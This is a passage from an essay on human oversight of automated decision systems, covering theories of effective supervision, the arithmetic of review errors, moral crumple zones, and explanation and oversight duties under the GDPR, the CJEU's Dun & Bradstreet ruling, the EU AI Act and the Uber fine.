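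Benk and Miller's results support giving people evidence to weigh instead of a recommendation, at least where the balance between two kinds of mistake matters. But doing this didn't make their participants more accurate, so a hospital that wanted fewer errors overall would need a different approach.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them, although they didn't test this. Hiding them would keep the screen clear for ordinary cases. But people are most likely to ask when a result surprises them, and in the mood-meter study the explanation tended to reassure the people who were surprised.

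Explanations aimed at one fault may work better than general ones. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which explanations about fairness made the decisions fairer. The plus and minus signs in the Joint Research Centre's study also exposed unfairness but did not prevent it, so the form of the explanation or the person's incentives must matter a good deal.

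The professionals in that study wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, neither of which any display of the model's reasoning could provide. Participants in the apartment experiments learned the real prices during practice, but a recruiter who turns someone down almost never learns how that person would have done the job.

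## What human supervision of a decision system requires

Recognising errors is only part of supervising a system, and an invented case helps to show what else it takes.

Suppose a government pays a heating allowance to every household whose income over the past twelve months was below 20,000 euros. The government publishes this rule, and a computer applies it without mistakes. A man who lives alone and earned 2,000 euros a month loses his job at the end of October and applies at the end of November. His income for the twelve months is 22,000 euros, so the computer rejects his application, although he now has no income. If he stays out of work, he will qualify at the end of January, when much of the winter is over. A benefits officer reviews the rejection.

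### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that someone in the officer's position needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to reliably reduce a system's risks.

Causal power means that the supervisor can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An override button gives her this power only if it works. If the payment software restores the computer's result overnight, the button is a "pseudo-option". If the button works but she must write two pages to justify using it, she has a real option, though an unattractive one.

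A supervisor has epistemic access when she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. She doesn't need to know everything, but in this case she needs to know that the man has lost his job.

Self-control means that the supervisor can choose and carry out any of the actions open to her. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can boredom, if the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

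A supervisor has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A bonus for every file she closes would work against these intentions. Having to justify her decisions could make her more careful, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may let bad decisions stand.

In their scheme, measures that make a system easier to understand improve only epistemic access, which is one of the four conditions. Even if publishing a rule always led people to understand it, the officer would have only part of what she needs to meet that condition. The heating formula, for example, is completely clear but contains nothing about the man's job.

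The definition is vague about how much knowledge or power is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues accept this because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. The vagueness makes the conditions more useful for diagnosing why supervision fails than for showing that it works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is easier to measure.

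### Whose reasons the system follows

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers another influential account, which starts from the system instead of the supervisor and was developed mainly for weapons that select their own targets. The paper argues that a person "in the loop" isn't enough for control, since that person might only press a button when a light goes on. It proposes two necessary conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

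A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. We can test this by asking what would happen if the facts were different. The government pays the allowance because some people can't afford to heat their homes. When the man lost his job, that reason began to apply to him, but the formula's output stayed the same.

A system can have decided every case correctly so far and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, in a year when everyone kept their jobs, the heating formula might make no mistakes, and officials could easily mistake it for a measure of need.

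Later work distinguishes reasons close to an action from reasons further from it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can follow the close reasons perfectly and still fail on the distant ones. The computer handles this file exactly as the office wants, by comparing one number with another, but it fails to serve the purpose for which the government created the allowance.

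The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. It isn't enough for one person to understand the first and another the second. Suppose the economist who designed the formula knows that it reacts slowly to job losses, but assumes that officers will correct such cases and feels no responsibility for them. The officer knows that people will hold her responsible, but thinks such cases are too rare to look for. The system then fails the condition, even though both of them can read the whole rule.

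On this account, the officer doesn't have to be in control. If the formula used last month's income, it would respond to the man's job loss without anyone reviewing his file. Control also doesn't guarantee good results, since a government that wanted to pay as few people as possible could have full control of a formula that did so. The conditions are also hard to apply. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet described the general properties a system needs to meet them.

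### What a supervisor has to know

Supervising the allowance involves at least three tasks, which may fall to different people.

| Task | What the person must know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a case | When this output is wrong | This man lost his job in October |
| Reviewing the system | Which errors recur, how often and for whom | The formula refuses many people who have just lost their jobs |
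| Stopping the system | When carrying on would do more harm than stopping | A faulty update has made the computer less accurate than the staff who would replace it |

Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which often uses results collected over days or weeks to redesign or retrain the system. They add a compliance layer, in which someone enforces legal and contractual duties.

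A full trace of the computer's steps in the man's case would show that his income over twelve months was 22,000 euros, that the limit was 20,000 euros, and that the computer refused him because his income was not below the limit. The trace is faithful, and anyone can check it. But the officer would learn more from a two-minute phone call, because the fact that makes the decision wrong isn't in the file, so the trace can't show her the error.

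The reviewer could read 10,000 such traces without finding a faulty step. To discover the pattern, she would have to find out what happened to the people the formula refused and compare those who had recently lost work with everyone else.

The person who can stop the system needs to know how its error rate compares with that of staff working by hand. If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and staff would be wrong in 8 per cent, stopping it would add errors as well as delays. If an update raises the system's error rate to 15 per cent, stopping it makes sense even if nobody yet knows what the update changed.

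A trace helps with some faults. If the software had departed from the published rule, as happened in Arkansas, or if the file had recorded income the man never earned, the trace could have exposed the mistake.

A reviewer also needs to know when to look more closely, and her confidence is a poor guide. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects without visible signs of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others had found evidence of a defect but misread it.

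### When a second look adds errors

A reviewer who catches most of a system's errors can still make the results worse. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 500 (5 per cent) are wrong and 9,500 are correct. An officer reviews them all and catches 60 per cent of the errors, so she fixes 300 and misses 200. But she also overrides some correct decisions, and if she overrides more than 300 of them, her review adds more errors than it removes.

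| Share of correct decisions she overrides | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 5 per cent | 200 | 475 | 675 |
| 2 per cent | 200 | 190 | 390 |

If she wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the correct decisions, the office would do better without her. There are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even a small rate of wrong overrides creates many new errors. She fixes 300 errors, so she reduces the total only if she wrongly overrides fewer than 300 of the 9,500 correct decisions, or about 3.2 per cent.

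The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on it. If the system is wrong at rate *e* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrides less than *ce* ÷ (1 − *e*) of the correct decisions. For a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors, this limit is 15 per cent when a fifth of the system's decisions are wrong, but only about 0.6 per cent when one in a hundred is.

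Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the table, the officer is right in 300 of 775 overrides (39 per cent) when she adds errors overall, and in 300 of 490 (61 per cent) when she reduces them. The office can estimate the share that are right by investigating a sample of her overrides, even if nobody can explain the computer's decisions.

But some errors matter more than others. Suppose all 10,000 decisions are refusals, and leaving someone without heating is three times as bad as paying someone who doesn't qualify. An override is then worth making if it has more than a one in four chance of being right. Even the officer who leaves 675 errors does more good than harm, because the 300 people she helps, weighted three times, count for 900 against her 475 wrong payments.

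Choosing which files she sees also helps. Suppose the office sends her only the 1,000 applicants whose income has recently dropped, and these include 300 of the 500 errors. With the same skill as before, she fixes 180 errors and wrongly overrides 35 of the 700 correct decisions. The total falls to 355 errors, even though she still overrides 5 per cent of the correct decisions she sees, the same rate that added so many errors when she reviewed every file.

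### Less than a minute per file

An officer who works 160 hours a month and must review 10,000 decisions in that time has about 58 seconds for each. If an explanation takes 20 seconds to read, that is more than a third of her time. A better explanation might take only ten seconds, but she would still have no time for a ten-minute investigation that included phoning the applicant. At ten minutes each, she could investigate 960 cases a month, nearly all of the 1,000 preselected files. To investigate all 10,000, the office would need more than ten officers, who could then make the decisions themselves.

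Some systems also act too fast for anyone to review their decisions as they happen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of collision avoidance systems in airliners, which pilots normally obey in a split-second emergency. A pilot can override the system but has no time to study its reasoning, even if it displays an explanation. They argue that pilots must therefore check in advance, or have others check for them, whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. Pilots in turn rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and an explanation can help all these people before a flight.

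### Green's case against relying on human oversight

If people often can't supervise algorithms well, then laws that require them to do so may be worse than useless. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen insist on human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. His argument concerns people who judge individual decisions as the algorithm makes them, so it applies to the benefits officer but not to someone who reviews the whole system. It goes roughly like this:

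1. Governments allow officials to use flawed algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. People can't reliably correct these algorithms.
3. So the flaws continue to cause harm.
4. The promise of oversight still reassures legislators and the public, who therefore examine the algorithms less closely.
5. When something goes wrong, the leaders who chose the algorithm can blame the person who oversaw it.
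6. So a rule that requires human oversight can make a flawed system acceptable without making it safer.

The claim that people can't correct algorithms is the most open to dispute. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which operators caught a system's mistakes, and they argue against dismissing oversight before anyone has established what makes it effective.

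Green accepts that better design could help but doubts it could solve the problem. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. The arithmetic above supports this worry. But a reviewer doesn't always have to beat the algorithm at its own task. The benefits officer can correct the formula by phoning the man, without being better than it at comparing incomes with a limit. If she has only the file, Green's objection seems decisive.

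Green relies on cases for the claim that oversight reassures people. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court required a written list of concerns about the tool to accompany the score, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and needs a better safeguard than discretion if it does. He overstates the contradiction, because a score that made no difference to Loomis could still affect other defendants. But his complaint about the safeguard is fair, because a judge can't use a list of general concerns to identify which scores are wrong.

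Green also describes how Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as precise and objective, then answered critics by calling it merely a "second opinion". These examples show that institutions use human oversight to defend their algorithms, but not how many of those algorithms governments would have rejected without a promise of oversight, so this is probably the least tested part of the argument.

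Green says that if officials trust an algorithm only when people override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. That is good advice for the heating formula, which could simply count recent income. It works less well for unforeseen circumstances, which are a large part of why people are given discretion. Green would have people make the decisions that need a lot of discretion, with help from an algorithm only where research shows that it improves the results.

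Some objections to an algorithm would remain even if reviewers caught every error. Critics of police facial recognition, for example, object to the surveillance itself, and Green argues that effective oversight would make such a system harder to oppose. But this is an argument against the system and gives no reason to want less accurate review.

Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agency, although public review can fail too, as it did when the NHS launched the liver score despite patients' objections.

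### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people who are responsible for a system they barely control can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two fairly junior pilots in control. They had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the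 warning came back.

Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made serious mistakes. But American news reports concentrated on those mistakes and gave much less attention to the sensors. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes. Elish concludes that control had spread to many people and machines while responsibility stayed with the pilots.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only if patients reported pain, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press reported it. Elish infers that crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident. They also seem more likely when an operator appears to have had a chance to intervene. We can't tell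 from a few well-known accidents how common this pattern is, but they suggest a danger for the benefits officer. Because the whole rule was on her screen, outsiders could easily assume she could have corrected the decision.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations can create a false impression of control. It is mainly concerned with the people a decision affects. An applicant who learns why a computer refused him may seem at fault for not changing his circumstances, even if he couldn't have changed them.

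Green describes a case in Detroit in which police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If that means 96 of every 100 matches were false, detectives who rejected 90 per cent of the false matches and accepted every true one would still accept about ten false matches for every four true ones. More careful detectives might have prevented this arrest, but they couldn't have made the system reliable.

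The same dispute has arisen over hiring software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday software, and every company rejected him. Workday argues that employers make the decisions. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, replies that the employers' reviewers often have "agency without authority". The system is designed to process applications quickly and gives reviewers little practical chance to refuse a recommendation. Yet they are involved enough in the decision to be blamed for it, and the records show only that a person approved the result.

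Reviewers seem to notice when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI offered them six, four, two or one of six possible actions, and they could always reject every action offered. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People offered a single action felt less responsible than those offered two or more, but they didn't consider the developer any more responsible.

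People given only one action also made the best decisions, because the simulated AI always removed unsuitable actions and kept the right one whenever it existed. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six, and chose no more accurately. An agency that wants its officer to be responsible for her decisions therefore has to leave her a real choice and accept that she will sometimes choose wrongly.

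## What the law accepts as an explanation and as human oversight

The law partly determines how much choice an office leaves its reviewers and what it tells the people they refuse. In Europe the main rules come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

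An organisation that makes such decisions must also give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant that a bank, for example, had to provide its formula, a summary of the formula or its reasons for refusing a particular applicant.

The regulation mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but only in its preamble, which isn't binding. The right had appeared in an earlier draft, and some scholars concluded that lawmakers had left it out of the binding articles on purpose. On their reading, people could learn how a system works in general but not why it reached a particular decision about them. Others replied that information can hardly be meaningful if it leaves a person unable to contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled most of this dispute in February 2025.

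### Ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

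Dun & Bradstreet had told CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found this inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet added nothing, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then went to court herself to have the ruling enforced.

The information she had received described her credit standing as very good, while the assessment behind the refusal rated her a bad risk for a contract of 10 euros a month. The company's explanation was short and easy to follow, but it apparently described a different calculation from the one behind the refusal.

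The Vienna court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose. The expert said it would have to disclose at least the data about CK, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. Apart from the applicant's own data, this is roughly what SCHUFA now publishes. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the information was true. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitles people to all of this, even if it includes trade secrets or other people's data.

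The CJEU held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The organisation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". Just handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail isn't enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining it. The CJEU reasoned mainly that people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't properly use their right to contest it.

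Disclosing everything is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining a decision. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result. Suppose, for example, that a bank relies on the SCHUFA score alone and refuses everyone below 800, including the invented applicant who scored 751. It could tell her that she would have scored 850 without the four inquiries from online shops, or 845 if she had stayed at her old address, and that either score would have been enough. This discloses much less than the full points list, but it answers a question she is likely to have.

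It is also a convenient standard for organisations with complicated models, because they only have to change a few entries and run the model again.

### What CK still can't check

Under the judgment, CK can learn which of her data counted and what would have changed the result, but the company doesn't have to justify its rule with evidence that people with those data pay their bills less often. She could use the explanation to dispute a wrong entry, but disputing the rule would need evidence that only the company is likely to have.

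The CJEU also didn't adopt the expert's list of other people's scores, but it did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had sent to CK. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision under which trade secrets generally took priority over a person's right of access.

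This makes someone better equipped responsible for checking whether an explanation is faithful. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, from Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, points out that the GDPR lets regulators demand "any information" they need for their tasks and carry out audits. A regulator could run the company's software on CK's data and compare the result with the letter she received. But someone has to suspect a problem first, and CK had unusually good reason to because her letter contradicted the refusal.

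The right applies only where Article 22 does, or at least that is the only situation the CJEU had to decide. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the CJEU had already largely stopped credit bureaus from avoiding Article 22 by saying that the bank makes the decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A bank that gives the score little weight and has its staff consider each application may still fall outside the rule.

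### How to write the letter

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published 31 pages of draft guidance on explaining automated decisions. It took comments until 26 May and planned to publish the final guidance later that year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's announcement of a workshop on the draft.

PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that, under the Dutch draft, everyone should be able to get a general explanation before a decision, and a person who asks about their own case should also get a specific one. The specific explanation includes the personal data that affected the decision, essential elements of the algorithm such as its weights and intermediate steps, and how the data led to the outcome. The organisation normally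 has a month to reply. Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (2026) similarly calls for global explanations before a decision and local ones after it.

A Finnish man asked why a lender had automatically rejected him and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He didn't need the formula to see that he had grounds for a complaint. This is the kind of answer the CJEU had in mind, and it can reveal discrimination that might not be apparent from a list of weights.

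The draft also sorts models by how easily an organisation can explain them. It classes small regressions, short sets of rules and small decision trees as "insightful", while larger versions of the same models take extra work to explain. This agrees with Lipton's view that size can matter more than the type of model. One insightful model predicts the price of a house in Groningen as 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for each square metre. A buyer can follow that calculation, but she can't learn from it why a square metre is worth 5,000 euros.

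"Opaque" models are at the other end, and the authority sees no technique that explains their decisions well enough. An organisation that wants to use one must first find out whether it can meet its duty to explain. A language model's own account of its decision doesn't count as an explanation, which fits the experiments in which a model's account of its arithmetic left out one of the routes it had used.

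Some of the draft's advice on wording is less convincing. It rightly rejects "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" as a reason for refusing a loan, and prefers a plain statement that the lender rejected the application and that the amount requested had the most significant impact. An applicant would probably conclude that she should ask for less. But a feature can receive the most credit for a refusal even though a moderate change to it would make no difference, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved for several popular attribution methods. "We would have approved a loan of 8,000 euros" is just as plain, and the lender can check that it is true.

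The draft also cites an Amsterdam court that objected to words such as "may" and "possibly" in explanations. Avoiding these words is good advice for explaining a points list, but a company that does so when explaining a neural network might sound more certain than its explanation software justifies.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's 2024 AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used to sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

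Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions covering matters such as the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight. These instructions are closer to the safety information for a medicine than to a description of the algorithm. Publishing the model's weights is neither required nor sufficient for compliance.

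Article 14 requires the provider, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

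These articles cover knowledge and power fairly well, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. They do less to prevent exhaustion, and they don't prohibit a bonus for closing files quickly. Article 14 mentions automation bias but requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI's advice shifted people's choices towards men despite a warning about discrimination.

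Article 86 gives the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must provide them, and it can't refuse on the grounds that a member of staff made the final decision. In that respect the right is broader than the GDPR's. But "main elements" could mean much less than the "procedure and principles actually applied". A letter saying that software ranked the applications and a manager chose from the top ten might be enough.

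None of these duties has much practical effect yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

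Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amended timetable doesn't postpone. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

The Act also leaves out many of the simplest algorithms. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a program that applies a fixed income limit to a heating allowance would probably not count as AI. The GDPR has no such exclusion, because Article 22 applies to any automated processing of personal data that leads to a serious enough decision.

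### Uber's suspended drivers

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions of this kind involved rules that a driver could easily have understood. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber. According to the authority's statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. The authority found that the software made the deactivation permanent if ratings stayed low.

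The case began when 171 French drivers complained to a human rights organisation, and it covers 2018 to 2022. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator, which worked on the case with the Dutch one, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions.

Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) confirmed in November that Uber had appealed, so a court may still reduce or annul the fine.

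If Uber had published its minimum rating and shown each driver how the software calculated the average, that might have resolved the complaint about information. But on the authority's reading of the law, the deactivations would still have been unlawful, because the software applied the rule without anyone assessing the result.

A person could have added facts about the circumstances of a trip. According to Reuters, Uber's systems flagged some drivers on suspicion of taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare. A log might show that a route was 40 per cent longer than the shortest one, and a perfect explanation of the suspension would repeat that figure. But whether the driver was cheating depends on, for example, whether a road was closed or the passenger asked to stop at a pharmacy, which a reviewer could find out by asking.

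Uber probably had enough time for proper human review, at least of deactivations for low ratings. It says that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for this reason in 2021, a figure it offered to argue that the fine is disproportionate. That is about one every two working days, so a single employee could have spent many hours on each. The number of fraud suspensions may have been much larger.

*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (PPC Land, 2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, as saying that a human should have "looked at" the decisions to block drivers first. On its own, that would be a very weak requirement. According to the same article, the regulator went further in its earlier draft on human intervention, stating that reviewers need genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. An Amsterdam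 appeal court took a similar view in April 2023, in one of the Uber and Ola cases that Metikoš (2023) discusses, when it found that the human contribution to some of Uber's dismissals for fraud was little more than symbolic.

Respondents to the authority's 2025 consultation on human intervention said that genuine review can be difficult because assessors find some algorithms virtually impossible to follow, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* (2025). This objection is serious when a reviewer has to check a neural network's forecast, but it hardly applies to an average customer rating.

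In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, the law behind the fine, as a list of conditions under which organisations may make decisions automatically. PPC Land reports that the proposal would also clarify that a company may leave a decision to a computer even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the omnibus that postponed the AI Act's duties. Courts are still enforcing the existing rules. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, four months before SCHUFA introduced the score that anyone can add up.

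### When a reviewer switches off the rules

Other places have also had to decide what a reviewer must be able to do, and what follows legally if an organisation has one.

| Rules | What the person must do or be able to do | If the organisation has such a person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Intervene in a way that makes a real difference | The limits on solely automated decisions don't apply |
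| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override and stop it | The organisation has met one duty, and the others still apply |
| United Kingdom, 2025 Act | Be meaningfully involved in taking the decision | The safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply |
| California, from January 2027 | Know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | The rules on automated decisions don't apply |
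| Italy, public bodies | Make the decision and take sole responsibility for it | The body may use AI in support of the decision |

The United Kingdom loosened its version of the GDPR with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Mills & Reeve, companies can now make many significant decisions automatically on the basis of their legitimate interests, if they inform people and let them contest the result before a human reviewer. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, opened a consultation on draft guidance. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) describes the draft as the regulator's first detailed interpretation of the new provisions. The draft includes new material on how organisations can tell whether a decision is solely automated,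 according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

California's regulations are the most specific about what an individual reviewer must do. The requirement to consider other relevant information is especially useful, because it would rule out an officer who only checks the computer's arithmetic. The benefits officer would have to find out that the man had lost his job, or at least look at something besides the twelve-month total. The requirement to know how to interpret an output is more modest. A doctor can know that a risk score of 8 means an 8 per cent chance of complications without knowing how the software calculated it.

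Colorado's rules are also due to start in January 2027. An earlier version, the state's AI Act of 2024, entitled people who received an adverse decision to the principal reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. It did not specify what the reviewer had to know.

Under Italy's Law 132 of 2025, public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, and the official remains solely responsible for them. Public bodies should also train their staff and let the people concerned find out how the system works. But the law doesn't specify what an official must understand before signing. An official who is solely responsible for a decision but can't assess the system that supported it is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

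The table's last column matters as much as the standards. In the EU, the United Kingdom and California, a company can escape a set of duties by involving a person, so it has a reason to do this as cheaply as the definition allows. If regulators accept a weak reviewer, the applicant can lose the right to an explanation and gain little in return. Green's complaint that human oversight can make flawed systems acceptable applies most clearly to these rules. The AI Act avoids the problem because employing an overseer doesn't cancel anyone's right to an explanation under Article 86.

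### Demands that nobody could meet

None of these laws clearly requires anything that the theorems rule out. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every possible program, but a provider under Article 13 has to describe only one system and its known or foreseeable risks. Rao claims that regulators can't combine unrestricted AI with readable explanations and negligible error, but this claim is about simple substitutes for a whole model, which neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires. A court could create a problem by reading "concise" as "the shortest possible reason", which may be infeasible to compute. The CJEU seems to have meant only that the explanation should be short enough to read.

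The hardest requirement to meet is the CJEU's demand for the "procedure and principles actually applied". This is easy for a points list, but nobody can yet fully describe the procedure a large neural network has learned. Méloux and colleagues found that even a tiny network can have thousands of descriptions that all pass the usual tests. Researchers did recover the procedure of the network that does clock arithmetic, so the demand may not be impossible to meet. But a lender can't delay its reply until someone has done the same for its credit model.

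How much this matters depends on which explanations the courts accept. If a lender only has to say what would have changed the result, as the CJEU suggested for CK's case, it can explain a network's decisions without knowing the network's internal procedure. The Dutch draft seems stricter. It lists this kind of explanation among the available techniques but cites a study that found none of the techniques complete enough for a person to check the decision.

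On the stricter view, the duty to explain limits which models an organisation may use for fully automated decisions. This seems a reasonable legal response to a technical gap, because the burden falls on the organisation that chose the model. A lender whose network fails the test could switch to a simpler model, or keep the network and have an employee make the final decision. If an employee decides, the GDPR's right to an explanation might no longer apply. The applicant would then have to rely mainly on Article 86, and the lender could answer her without describing how the network reached its result.

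## Supervising a system without an explanation of it

An employee who uses a network that nobody can explain to help her make decisions may still be able to supervise it if she has another way to find its mistakes. People rely on many things they don't understand. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of paracetamol, which people have taken for decades although scientists still don't fully know how it relieves pain. People trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions behind them.

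### Krishnan's case against interpretability as a goal

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is the wrong goal. People want it because they hope it will help them justify a model's results, find discrimination, or combine the model's output with their own judgement. According to Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, Krishnan holds that we can describe each of these aims without mentioning interpretability, so we should pursue them directly. For example, a bank that worries about discrimination against women could measure how its model treats them without finding out what each weight does.

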